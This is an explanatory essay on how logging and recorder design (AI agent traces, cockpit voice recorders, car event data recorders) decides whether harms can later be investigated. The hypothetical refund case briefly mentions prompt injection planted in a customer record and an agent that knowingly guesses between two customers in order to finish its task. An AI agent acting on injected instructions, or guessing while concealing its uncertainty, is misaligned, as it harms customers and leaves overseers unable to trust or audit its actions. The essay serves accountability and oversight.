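# Design choices that destroy the evidence needed to hold AI systems to account

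## What a later investigation needs, and where design can lose it

When an AI system causes harm, investigators rely on logs, stored inputs, sensor data, version histories and internal documents. The system's designers and operators decided which of these records would exist and how long they would last, usually well before anything went wrong. Regulators require airliners to carry crash-proof recorders, but most software logs whatever its engineers found useful for fixing bugs. This difference mattered less when AI systems mainly produced text for a person to read. Many now send messages, make payments and delete files, and a victim may need to find out months later how one of those actions came about.

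Accountability means being able to establish what a system did, why, and who must answer for it, and to act on the finding. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) uses a model from the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in which an actor owes a forum an account of its conduct, the forum questions that account, and consequences may follow. The forum can be a court, a regulator, a professional body, a parliament or the public, and each needs different information. For example, a court assigning liability for a harm needs more information than the injured person does, and in a different form.

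An investigation has to establish what happened, why it happened and who could have prevented it, and the investigators have to be able to show all this to an outsider who trusts nobody involved. Establishing who could have prevented it has become harder. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026) point out in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* that in the early 2020s one could reasonably look to the team that built an application, whereas responsibility now runs along a chain from the developer of the underlying model to the application's developer to the user.

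### What an AI agent consists of

An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a browser or a command line, over many steps. The model itself is a large trained network that only takes in and produces text. Ordinary software around it carries out actions such as making payments and opening files. That software also assembles the context, which is everything the model receives at a given step: the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer or the company deploying the agent), the user's request, documents fetched from a database, and the results of earlier steps.

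The model's output often begins with a chain of thought, the text a model writes for itself while working towards an answer or action. The output may then contain a tool call, a request in a fixed format for an action such as refunding an order. The surrounding software checks permissions, perhaps asks a person to approve, carries out the request and adds the result to the context for the next step. A trace is the step-by-step record of the run's inputs, reasoning, tool calls, results and outputs. Some sources call it a transcript or trajectory.

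A trace exists only if someone builds the software to keep it. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) observe that the evidence closest to an incident, such as the context assembled for the model and the model's internal working state, lasts only briefly and that operators rarely save it. Evidence that lasts, such as the model's weights (the numbers set during training), may be the hardest for an investigator to access.

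### A refund of 9,000 dollars

In a hypothetical case, a furniture retailer lets an agent handle refunds but requires a human to approve any above 5,000 dollars. Maria Keller returns a kitchen and asks for her money back. The agent sends 9,000 dollars to Martin Keller, another customer, and Maria complains three weeks later. With a full trace, the retailer could probably settle the matter in an afternoon. Removing one record at a time, while keeping the rest, shows what each record is for.

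An investigation needs the text that the agent retrieved. The log shows that the agent searched the customer database and then paid Martin, but the text that the search returned is gone. The database may have merged the two accounts, so that the agent acted correctly on a bad record, or the record may have been fine and the model misread it. Someone may also have planted an instruction in the file for the agent to follow, an attack known as prompt injection. Repeating the search returns only the current record, which a clerk may have corrected since. The retailer's data team and the model's provider can therefore blame each other, and nobody can refute either.

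Now suppose the document survives, but the log identifies the model only by its product name, and the provider has since replaced the model behind that name. Investigators run the current model on the saved context a hundred times, and it picks Maria every time. The old version may have had a defect that the update removed, or both versions may make this error very rarely. The retailer cannot tell whether the old version caused the mistake, or whether it should recheck all the other refunds from the same weeks. Dehghantanha and Homayoun identify silent updates by providers as an obstacle for outside investigators, and list proving which version was running as an unsolved problem.

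If the chain of thought is missing, the investigators know only what the model received and what it did. Both Kellers were in the context. The model may have overlooked Maria, or it may have written that two customers matched and that it would pick one to finish the task, which would be a much worse sign for everything else the agent does. A chain of thought is imperfect evidence, since the text may not match the process that produced the action. But without it, investigators can find almost nothing in a single run to distinguish an oversight from a knowing guess.

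The approval log bears on the 5,000-dollar rule, and in *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) specify what goes wrong without it. An auditor checks a rule π against a log L and gets one of three results: comply, violate, or ⊥, which means undecidable from the record. If a field that the rule depends on is absent from every logged step that could bear on the rule, then π(L) = ⊥, however many other events the log contains. They concede that this result is not deep, but it matters in practice because whoever chooses the log's fields also chooses, in advance, which rules anyone can later check.

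In the Keller case, an employee may have clicked "approve" without reading the name, or the software may have skipped the check, so the retailer cannot say who could have prevented the payment. A blank in the record can also mean either that no approval took place or that the software failed to record one. Nian and colleagues accept that their measure of how much of a run a log covers does not distinguish these two cases, and they suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase.

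Whichever of the four records is missing, the bank statement still shows that 9,000 dollars went to Martin. It is an independent channel, meaning a second source of evidence that does not fail or err for the same reason as the first. The retailer can therefore always prove the harm, but a missing record can leave it unable to prove what caused the harm or who was responsible.

Even the complete trace would not show who set the limit at 5,000 dollars or whether anyone tested the agent on customers who share a surname, because these things happened before the run. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes records from a system, which describe how it ran, from records about it, which describe how people commissioned, built and monitored it. The concepts of traceability and reviewability cover both kinds. Traceability, as Joshua Kroll defines it in *Outlining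 Traceability* (2021), requires establishing how a system worked, how it was created and for what purpose, in a way that explains its behaviour. Reviewability, which Cobbe and colleagues propose, comes from English administrative law, where courts mostly ask whether the process behind a decision was proper, not whether the decision was right. A reviewable system has technical and organisational record-keeping at every stage, from commissioning to later investigation. Cobbe and colleagues want this information to be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the forum that will receive it, and they warn that recording everything threatens privacy and can make important information hard to find.

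### Where the evidence goes missing

Design can lose a piece of evidence at six points:

- Nothing senses the fact. The retailer's approval screen has no means of registering whether the employee ever opened the customer's file.
- The software has the fact in memory but never writes it to storage, as with a context that vanishes after each step.
- A newer recording overwrites it, because the log has a fixed size.
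- A person or an automatic rule deletes the record once it has served its immediate purpose.
- The record survives, but nobody can verify that it is unaltered, or rerun the system to test what it seems to show.
- Only the party under investigation holds it.

A record can get past one of these points and fail at the next. A log entry may also survive with too little detail to be useful. Nian and colleagues describe a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned. An auditor who counts logged actions would find nothing missing. Sometimes a missing record is the only visible sign of a failure. *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (2026) describes an agent that reserves resources in another operator's network and then changes its plan; if no record shows that the old reservation was released, the operator cannot safely complete or undo the job.

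The party under investigation is often the only one holding the evidence about an AI system, because so many companies share in running it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give the example of a financial adviser's agent that steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm that deployed the agent can read prompts, logs and tool calls but cannot inspect the model. The model's provider can test whether someone poisoned the training data. An outside regulator may see only inputs and outputs and have to experiment on a substitute model, which gives much less confidence in the result. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers and deployers may hold chains of thought and system details that people reporting an incident never see. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for systems of many agents, identifies the central weakness as the fact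 that "the record is produced by the suspects".

The remedy at each point of loss depends on whether the evidence never existed, was destroyed or was withheld. No court can order a company to hand over facts that were never sensed or stored. Overwriting or deleting evidence may bring penalties under the law of spoliation if the holder had a duty to preserve it. Withheld evidence still exists, so a judge can order its release. A record that nobody can verify does not fit neatly into any of these categories, because investigators have it but cannot rely on it.

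The nH Predict litigation is a case of withholding. The tool, from a company called naviHealth that the American insurer UnitedHealth acquired in 2020, estimates, among other things, how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. Patients and their families sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors to end coverage. According to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022, and UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days. The company denies the central allegation, stating in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that only physicians deny coverage and that they do so without relying on nH Predict. It also called the plaintiffs'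 requests a fishing expedition and said it had already produced more than 5,500 documents.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026) gave UnitedHealth 21 days to produce documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted from it, whether they meant it to replace physicians' decisions, and how the company's internal AI Review Board oversaw it. UnitedHealth had resisted producing anything from before July 2019, but the court ordered policy and training documents going back to 2017 so that the plaintiffs could compare practice before and after the tool was introduced. The court let UnitedHealth withhold the tool's underlying data, rules, source code and medical guidelines because it found them irrelevant to the remaining contract claims. An expert would want those materials to rerun the tool on a patient's file.

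Cofone (2026), in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, argues that the most telling facts could be found without source code. A US Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the tool was in use, and the company's own records already showed this. The lawsuit also alleges that about nine in ten appealed denials were reversed, while only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Potter explains that the "90% error rate" people cite is this reversal figure from the complaint. It covers only the denials that someone challenged, probably the more doubtful ones, so it is not an error rate for all denials. Cofone is still right that the company could have published appeal and reversal rates without revealing how the tool works.

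Evidence that exists can still arrive late. Hilton (2026), in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim*, reported that the judge gave UnitedHealth 30 more days to hand over tens of thousands of documents. On 1 September 2026, nearly three years after the suit began, the court was still moving pretrial dates. Its *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts.

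### Avoidance, indifference and trade-offs

Evidence may be missing because of deliberate avoidance, indifference or an honest trade-off. In deliberate avoidance, a designer foresees that a record would embarrass the company and arranges not to have it. Indifference is probably more common. Nobody on the team thinks about a future investigator, so the relevant facts go unrecorded, which Cobbe and colleagues call "unwitting opacity". Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, still counts this as a choice by the system's controllers, even when it is "perhaps one born of laziness". In an honest trade-off, the designer weighs a record's value as evidence against privacy, security or cost and decides to keep less. A written reason from the time of the decision helps to distinguish a trade-off from avoidance, as does consistency. A company that cites privacy for deleting records of its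 agent's errors, while keeping the same customers' data for marketing, needs to explain the difference.

These differences in motive do not change what the record can prove, and Nian and colleagues' result does not depend on them. If the approval field is missing from the retailer's log, an investigator cannot determine from the log whether the 5,000-dollar rule was followed. This is true whether an engineer left the field out to shield a manager, forgot it, or dropped it to protect employees from surveillance. Motive starts to matter when a court or regulator decides who should bear the consequences of the gap.

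A single organisation can have mixed motives about record-keeping. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, recruited online and mostly with five years' experience or less, so the figures are a rough guide. Most respondents (87%) said their organisation automatically recorded information about the system. While 15% agreed that their organisation was failing to record things it should or would prefer to record, 16% said it had to record things it would rather not. Almost a quarter reported that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described colleagues who altered entries in bulk to meet their performance targets and changed them back after the audit.

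## Recording windows and triggers: flight recorders and car crash recorders

Regulators decide much of what flight recorders and car crash recorders keep. In the United States they also have to publish their reasons, their cost estimates and their answers to critics, so anyone can read the arguments over trade-offs that software companies mostly settle in private. Five design settings determine what a recorder can later prove:

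- The recording window is the stretch of time that the recorder holds before it overwrites or stops.
- The sampling rate is the number of readings per second. An action that begins and ends between two readings leaves no mark.
- The trigger is the condition that makes a recorder save what is in its temporary memory. If the condition never occurs, the length of the window is irrelevant.
- The channels are the things recorded, such as speed, braking or cockpit sound.
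- Survival means that the recorder keeps working when the power fails and that its memory comes through the impact.

Cockpit recorders run all the time, and someone has to stop them before they overwrite the evidence. Car recorders save data only when a trigger occurs. The two types therefore tend to lose evidence from different kinds of accidents.

### The two-hour loop

An airliner carries two recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed and control positions, and US rules have long required it to hold 25 hours of data. The cockpit voice recorder stores cockpit sound in a loop, overwriting the oldest part, and until recently US rules required it to hold at least two hours. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's final rule raising that minimum (FAA, 2026), engine noise, stall warnings and the clicks of switches help investigators work out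 engine speed, system failures and the time of each event. The pilots' conversation shows what they intended, how they shared the work and whether they understood their situation.

The recorder runs from when the aircraft powers up until it powers down, and it keeps only the last two hours. A catastrophic crash usually cuts the power, which preserves the recording of the two hours before it. After a less serious event, the crew lands and the power stays on, so the recorder overwrites the evidence until somebody switches it off. The two-hour loop therefore preserves evidence of disasters much better than evidence of near misses, although a near miss can reveal the same danger without anyone dying.

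In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The crew landed safely. According to Cyprus Mail's *No data captured on Alaska Airlines 737 cockpit voice recorder* (2024), nobody pulled the recorder's circuit breaker, and the maintenance team went to retrieve it at about the two-hour mark. By then the recorder had overwritten its audio of the emergency. The Daily Journal reported that Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, said her staff had no audio to help them understand the difficulties the crew had faced.

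A worse near miss had already prompted the NTSB to ask for longer recordings. In July 2017, an Air Canada Airbus A320 cleared to land in San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway. It descended to about 100 feet and flew over waiting aircraft before climbing away. The NTSB learned of the event 46 hours later, and the recorder had overwritten its recording of the approach before airline officials understood how serious the event was. Investigators still identified several safety problems, but they had no direct evidence of how the pilots made their decisions or what they thought they were looking at.

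The FAA lists 17 such events between 2002 and 2018, including engine fires, tail strikes, severe turbulence and a collision with a tow tractor. The NTSB counted at least 14 more investigations hampered by overwritten audio between 2018 and January 2024. Seven of these investigations involved runway close calls in early 2023, according to the Daily Journal.

A 25-hour loop would have saved many of these recordings but probably not all. The recorder runs only while the aircraft has power, so on an aircraft powered for 14 hours a day, 25 hours of recording covers a little under two days. The Air Canada notification, at 46 hours, would have been close to that limit. In Austin, Texas, in 2013, a crew lost pitch control during takeoff and the notification took four days. A recording window has to be longer than the time people need to notice a problem and tell an investigator. For the furniture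 retailer's refund agent, that time was three weeks.

### What the 25-hour rule requires

The FAA's rule took effect on 2 February 2026. It applies to aircraft that already had to carry a cockpit voice recorder, and the date depends on the type:

- Aircraft built on or after 16 May 2025 need a 25-hour recorder if an airline operates them under Part 121, the main US rules for airlines, or if they are airliner types with 30 or more passenger seats.
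- Aircraft of 27,000 kg (59,525 pounds) or more with 29 or fewer seats, such as large business jets, need one if built on or after 2 February 2027.
- Lighter aircraft need one if built on or after 2 February 2029.

The earliest date falls before the rule because Congress had set it in the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024. The United States acted later than the European regulator and the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets global standards, which already required 25 hours on aircraft over 27,000 kg built after 1 January 2021. Their requirements, however, leave out the lighter aircraft that the American rule includes.

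The FAA did not order owners to replace the recorders in existing aircraft, although the NTSB had asked in 2018 for such a retrofit by January 2024. One reason the FAA gave was that Congress had already legislated a retrofit for airliners, in an act that was not to be read as changing the scope of the rule the FAA was then drafting. The other was that the cost needed more study. Fitting a new aircraft with a 25-hour recorder instead of a two-hour one adds between almost nothing and about $5,209, while an existing aircraft needs a whole new unit at about $25,000. Replacing the recorders in the current fleet, which the FAA estimates at 23,273 aircraft, would cost roughly $582 million before discounting, compared with $151 million for the 30,363 aircraft it expects manufacturers to build over the next 20 years.

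The NTSB and L3Harris, a recorder manufacturer, disputed the FAA's estimate of the fleet's size. The NTSB counted 13,500 aircraft and L3Harris 8,243. The FAA replied that both had left out many small, private and cargo aircraft. It agreed that mechanics could swap the recorder in a modern aircraft during ordinary maintenance, but expected higher costs for some older aircraft.

In practice, this decision mostly affects private and business flying, which accounts for about half the fleet. The 2024 act's retrofit provision requires existing airliners to have 25-hour recorders by 16 May 2030, and the FAA's notice to operators, *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, confirms that this deadline needs no further rulemaking. The FAA expects about 78% of today's aircraft to be replaced within 20 years, so some two-hour recorders could still be in service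 in the 2040s.

The FAA put the total cost for new aircraft at no more than $69.7 million over 20 years, at a discount rate of 7%, or $6.6 million a year. It could not estimate how many accidents the extra audio would prevent, so it calculated a break-even point. At the government's standard value of $13.7 million per life, the rule's benefits would match its costs if it prevented about five deaths in 20 years. This is a sensible way to handle a benefit that nobody can measure in advance, and the value of a software log is hard to estimate for the same reason.

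### The pilots' objections

Thirty-seven of the 114 submissions to the FAA raised privacy. Several pilots' unions feared that recordings would be leaked or misused. The Independent Pilots Association argued that some countries already use cockpit recordings to prosecute crews, contrary to international standards. Other commenters pointed out that a 25-hour recording will usually include earlier flights unrelated to the accident, exposing their crews to scrutiny they would otherwise have avoided.

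The Teamsters union and four individual pilots argued that longer recordings could reduce safety, because pilots who worry about how an employer might interpret their words may say less to each other. Airlines train crews to speak up because silence in the cockpit has caused accidents. If these commenters are right, a longer recording could contain less useful evidence per hour and make flying slightly more dangerous. The FAA offered no evidence for or against this. The added effect is probably modest, since the recorder already runs throughout every flight, but until now pilots could count on most of what they said being erased within hours.

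The FAA replied that its regulations prohibit it from using a cockpit recording to impose civil penalties or to act against a pilot's licence. Other rules protect recordings that someone supplies voluntarily, and the agency knew of no case in which it had misused or leaked one. These limits on the FAA do not apply to the airline, which owns the recorder and gets it back after the investigation. The FAA said it has no jurisdiction over what an owner does with the audio. It told pilots to take such concerns to the operators, which are the employers many of them were worried about.

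Most of these objections are about who may use a recording and for what purpose, which a legislature could address without shortening the recording window. The worry about unrelated flights is different because it results directly from the window's length.

### When the power fails first

On 29 December 2024 a Jeju Air Boeing 737-800 landed on its belly at Muan in South Korea, overran the runway and hit an embankment, killing 179 of the 181 people on board. South Korean investigators found that both the cockpit voice recorder and the flight data recorder had stopped about four minutes before the impact. Those minutes covered the turn back towards the runway and the wheels-up landing, so they were probably the most important of the flight. Controllers' radio recordings and video of the landing survived, but they did not capture what the pilots said to each other or what their instruments displayed.

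A longer loop would not have helped, because a recorder cannot record without power. The second recorder did not capture those minutes either, because both stopped together. The remedy is a separate power supply. The FAA notes that the latest cockpit voice recorders contain a battery, so they can keep recording until the end of the flight even if the aircraft's electrical system fails. However, the agency's new rule does not address power loss, because the agency says it changes only the minimum recording time.

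### How a car's recorder decides what to save

An event data recorder, a car's crash recorder, saves a few seconds of data when a trigger such as a strong impact occurs. In the US, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates these devices under Part 563 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2023), the text of the rule before the latest changes took effect, distinguishes capturing data from recording it. While the car is moving, the device captures readings such as speed in a temporary memory that it continuously overwrites and that empties if the power fails. It records them, meaning it copies them to permanent memory, only when an "event" occurs.

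An event occurs when the car's forward or backward speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or when a restraint that cannot be reset, such as an airbag, deploys. A sideways change counts only if the manufacturer has chosen to record such changes. Because the crash may cut off the battery, capacitors power the copying of the data.

Part 563 does not oblige manufacturers to install a recorder. It sets minimum standards for light vehicles that have one, which included an estimated 99.5% of those from model year 2021. Every such recorder must store 15 items, among them:

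- speed, accelerator position and whether the brake was on, in the seconds before the crash
- the change of speed during the crash
- whether the driver wore a seat belt
- when the front airbags deployed
- whether the recorder finished writing the file.

The last item helps investigators interpret missing data, a problem that Nian and colleagues left open for agent logs. Manufacturers don't have to record steering, engine speed, anti-lock braking or stability control, but if they do, the data must meet the standard. The definition of event data excludes sound and video.

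The data in a car's crash recorder must survive the government's standard frontal and side crash tests. Manufacturers must also ensure that a tool for reading the recorder is commercially available, so an investigator with lawful access to the car does not need the manufacturer's cooperation. Few AI systems come with anything comparable.

Improving one feature of a recorder can make another worse. Ford told the regulator that the engine computer in a 2007 model could hold more than 20 seconds of data from before a crash. But that computer had no reserve power and did not meet the crash survival requirements. Ford later moved the recording function to the airbag control module, which met the requirements but kept only 5 seconds of data.

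### From 5 seconds to 20

NHTSA proposed a window of 8 seconds in 2004 and settled on 5 in 2006. According to *Event Data Recorders* (2024), the agency's final rule extending the window, it worried that a longer one might overload the recorder's processor and cause it to lose data. SAE International, an engineering standards body, instead recalled the cut as a compromise with drivers' privacy.

In 2015 Congress told the agency to find out how long a recording investigators need. Researchers at Virginia Tech first used stored crash data to check how often a 5-second window missed the start of a driver's attempt to avoid the crash. Where steering data existed, the recorder had missed the start of the steering in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of intersection crashes and 88% of crashes in which the car left the road. The researchers then measured how long such manoeuvres last, using studies that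 had continuously recorded ordinary people's driving. To cover 90% of cases, a recorder would need 6 seconds for cars leaving the road, 12.3 seconds for rear-end crashes and between 16 and 18.6 seconds for intersection crashes, depending on the number of lanes.

The 2024 rule raises the minimum pre-crash recording from 5 seconds at 2 samples a second to 20 seconds at 10 samples a second. For a car travelling at 100 km/h, the old minimum covers the last 139 metres before the crash, with a reading about every 14 metres, while the new one covers the last 556 metres, with a reading every 2.8 metres. The number of readings per channel rises from 11 to 201.

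The longer window can show that a driver ran a red light or rolled through a stop sign, if investigators also know the road layout and the timing of the signals. Faster sampling reveals short actions. In NHTSA's example, a driver who means to brake presses the accelerator to the floor for a quarter of a second. At 2 samples a second, the whole movement can fall between two readings. Even under the new rule, the sensors are not synchronised, so a reading labelled as one second before the crash may come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before it and the crash itself. At 100 km/h, that is an uncertainty of about 30 metres.

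Manufacturers and engineers objected mainly to the 20-second recording window. General Motors already recorded 8 seconds and considered that more than sufficient. SAE predicted that the extra time would nearly always show a car driving normally. It also argued that the cars in the study were too old, since automatic braking might have prevented some of the crashes or activated within the last 5 seconds. NHTSA replied that anti-lock brakes in the driving studies had come on between 2 and 9 seconds before a crash, so 5 seconds was not always enough to capture even the car's own systems. The critics have a point about the exact figure, since the agency acknowledges that 12.3 seconds would have covered 90% of cases if intersections were excluded. The argument for faster sampling looks stronger, and SAE unintentionally supported it by pointing out that drivers can press the brake several times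 within one second.

NHTSA responded to privacy concerns by saying that the recorders hold no personally identifiable data and overwrite everything unless a trigger occurs. It also pointed to the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, under which the data belong to the car's owner or lessee. Others need that person's consent or an order from a court or other authority to access the data, with an exception for safety research that does not identify anyone. Drivers who own their cars therefore have control over their recordings that airline pilots lack, because a pilot's employer owns the recorder.

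NHTSA estimated that the rule to lengthen the recording window would cost between $0.87 and $2.20 per vehicle. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, put the cost at $5.40 per vehicle, plus $8.4 million per manufacturer for development and testing. Even $5.40 is small compared with the price of a car, but Part 563 lets manufacturers spend less by recording less. The recorder itself is voluntary, and the rule's window and sampling rate apply to steering, engine speed, anti-lock braking and stability control only if the manufacturer records them. The Alliance warned that some companies might drop optional channels or switch the recorder off. NHTSA did not expect them to switch it off, and gave them more time to comply. But it also noted that a manufacturer short of memory could comply by storing only the required items. The longer window could therefore leave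 some cars recording fewer channels.

Some carmakers also voluntarily record the status of automatic emergency braking, cruise control and lane-departure warnings. The NTSB commented that more data is needed on crashes involving driver-assistance systems than Part 563 requires, and several other commenters wanted the rule to require it. NHTSA said that requiring this data, or a record of whether the driver or the automation was in control, was out of scope.

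Manufacturers have since won a further delay. The 2024 rule would have applied to most new cars from 1 September 2027. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), published on 18 May, instead phases in the new minimum. It applies to 25% of a manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles built in the year from 1 September 2028, 50% the next year, 75% the year after, and all of them from 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers have until 1 September 2032, and companies that alter vehicles or build them in stages have until 1 September 2033. Many new cars will still come with the 5-second recorder during the phase-in. The agency expects the delay to save the industry between $36 million and $90 million, mostly because companies can wait for a scheduled redesign. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that full compliance would come more than a decade after the deadline Congress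 set.

### Crashes that trigger nothing

A longer recording window does not help if the recorder does not register the crash as an event. Suppose a car weighing 1,800 kg hits a pedestrian weighing 75 kg at 50 km/h. If the impact brings the pedestrian up to the speed of the car, conservation of momentum means that the car loses 75/1,875 of its speed, or 2 km/h. The trigger threshold is 8 km/h, which the car would reach only if it were travelling at 200 km/h. Airbags seldom deploy in such a collision either, so the recorder may save nothing about a fatal crash. Even very hard braking slows a car by only about 5 km/h in 150 milliseconds, which is not enough to trigger the recorder. Car recorders therefore lose near misses too, though for a different reason from the cockpit loop.

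One commenter warned NHTSA that the threshold may miss collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety suggested using the activation of automatic emergency braking as an additional trigger. NHTSA left the threshold unchanged because its proposal had covered only duration and sampling rate. Part 563 requires the device to lock its memory after an airbag deployment, but a later event can overwrite data saved from a lesser one.

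Triggers can also distort statistics about a whole fleet. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company over the mobile network, separately from the data stored in the car's event data recorder. When NHTSA closed its investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, in April 2024, it reported that Tesla mostly received data only on crashes that set off an airbag or another pyrotechnic restraint. By the agency's count, airbags deployed in 18% of the crashes that US police reported in 2021. A car without a mobile signal, or with an antenna damaged in the crash, might send nothing. The agency concluded that Tesla did not know of every crash involving Autopilot, or even every severe one, and that the crash rate was therefore uncertain.

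If crashes with Autopilot on resembled other crashes in this respect, the company's remote data would miss about four in every five that police recorded. The cars report their mileage whether or not they crash, so a crash rate calculated from these data would undercount crashes while counting miles roughly correctly, making the system look safer than it is. Comparing that rate with one for ordinary cars based on police reports would be misleading.

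Software that logs an agent's actions can have the same weakness. To save storage, the furniture retailer might keep a full trace only when a tool returns an error. The payment to Martin Keller returned no error, because the bank transferred 9,000 dollars as the agent requested.

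## Sensors removed and states never recorded

Even with a better trigger, a recorder can save only what the machine sensed. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) describes 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. In all 11 crashes for which the agency had detailed data, the car had registered the driver's hands on the steering wheel, yet no driver took evasive action between 2 and 5 seconds before impact. The steering wheel data would look the same whether the drivers were looking at their phones or watching the road and trusting the car to brake.

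A record is a function f of the situation x. If two situations produce the same record, so that f(x₁) = f(x₂), then any analysis g gives g(f(x₁)) = g(f(x₂)), and no future software can tell them apart from that record. Investigators may be able to recover a deleted file from a backup, but if nothing sensed a fact, they have to look for another source, such as a witness or a street camera.

### What a second record is worth

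An independent channel, such as the bank statement in the Keller case, is valuable because its errors have different causes from those in the first record. If two records of a yes-or-no fact are each wrong 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.25% of cases (0.05 × 0.05). A copy of the first record protects against losing the file, but it repeats any error in the original, so both are still wrong 5% of the time.

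The two independent records disagree in 9.5% of cases (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). Investigators can use the disagreements to find cases to check, but not to determine which record is wrong. With a third independent record of the same quality, they could go with the majority, which would be wrong in about 0.7% of all cases.

Real channels are seldom fully independent. The Jeju Air jet's two recorders, for example, stopped together. Suppose that fog blinds both of a system's sensors in 1% of cases, and that each sensor is still wrong 5% of the time overall. Both are then wrong in about 1.2% of cases, nearly five times the 0.25% expected if their errors were independent. So when judging a second sensor, what could make both fail together matters more than how good the second is on its own.

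### Tesla's cars without radar

Tesla's cars used to carry radar and ultrasonic sensors as well as cameras. Radar measures distance by timing the echo of a radio signal, and closing speed from the change in the echo's frequency. Ultrasonic sensors measure distances of up to a few metres by timing the echo of a sound pulse, and are mostly useful for parking. A camera records only an image, from which software has to infer distance. Tesla removed radar from the Model 3 and Model Y in 2021 and from the Model S and Model X in 2022. In October 2022, Tesla announced that it was removing the ultrasonic sensors too, starting with the Model 3 and Model Y (Electrek, 2022).

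Tesla argued that people drive by sight on roads designed for people, so cameras and neural networks should be able to do the same. Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote on Twitter in April 2021 that when radar and vision disagree, one should believe vision because it is more precise. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes private messages in which Musk wrote that radar "reduces signal/noise" and that cars would be safer with vision alone. He accepted that high-resolution radar would improve on pure vision but maintained that no such radar existed, a claim the article disputes. Tesla engineers reportedly warned him that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes. According to Teslarati's *Tesla replaces ultrasonic sensors with Tesla Vision on Model 3 & Y*, Tesla said it could replace the ultrasonic sensors' readings with its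 occupancy network, software that uses camera images to work out which space around the car is occupied.

These are serious arguments about driving, because a car has to act within a fraction of a second and a false radar echo from a bridge can make it brake unnecessarily. But an investigator, who has months to study the data, would want to know when radar and vision disagreed. Tesla could in principle have stopped using radar to drive the car and still logged its readings, although it would have had to keep paying for the hardware.

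Suppose a car hits a stopped truck in fog. The car's log shows that its camera software placed the truck 90 metres away at a moment when the driver insists it was about 40. A stored radar reading of 40 metres would show that the car's equipment could detect the truck and that the camera software had misjudged the distance. Without radar, the only distance in the log is the camera software's disputed estimate.

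If the car saved the video, the investigator can still estimate the distance from it. With a camera whose focal length is 1,000 pixels, a truck 2.5 metres wide appears 1,000 × 2.5/d pixels wide when it is d metres away. At 50 metres it appears 50 pixels wide, and misplacing an edge by one pixel changes the estimate by about 1 metre. At 100 metres it appears 25 pixels wide, and the same error changes the estimate by about 4 metres. She would have to calculate the closing speed from several estimates, whereas radar measures it directly.

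Stored video may still show more than radar did. It captures brake lights, lane markings and pedestrians, while the car radars of that period returned a coarse set of echoes. Other people can also analyse it with other software, so it does not depend on the program that drove the car. NHTSA relied heavily on video. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which closed the Autopilot investigation, reports how long a hazard was visible before impact in 109 crashes. An attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least 5 seconds in 59 of them, and for at least 10 seconds in 19 of those 59. Radar had not prevented 11 of the 16 crashes in the 2022 report, since they happened before Tesla began dropping it in May 2021.

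But if glare or dust washes out the camera's picture, an analyst who reviews the video later gets the same white frame the car did. The frame shows that the camera was blinded, but it can't be used to work out how far away the truck was. Radio waves pass through fog and dust much better than light does, so radar is most valuable as evidence in the conditions where video is worst.

A sensor also leaves no evidence if nobody stores its readings. The US rule on event data recorders does not require them to store radar distances, so a car could steer by radar and have no record of those distances after a crash. Removing a sensor loses evidence only if the manufacturer would otherwise have logged its readings.

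No known investigation failed because a Tesla lacked radar or ultrasonic sensors. The nearest case is NHTSA's inquiry into nine crashes in glare, fog or airborne dust, one of them fatal. All involved Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system, which a person must still supervise. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) raises concerns that the system fails to detect when camera visibility is degraded, or to warn the driver in time. In crashes revealed by Tesla's responses, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency reached these findings without radar data. But it reported that limits in Tesla's internal data and labelling had prevented the company from identifying relevant crashes consistently, and it believes that some may have gone unreported as a result.

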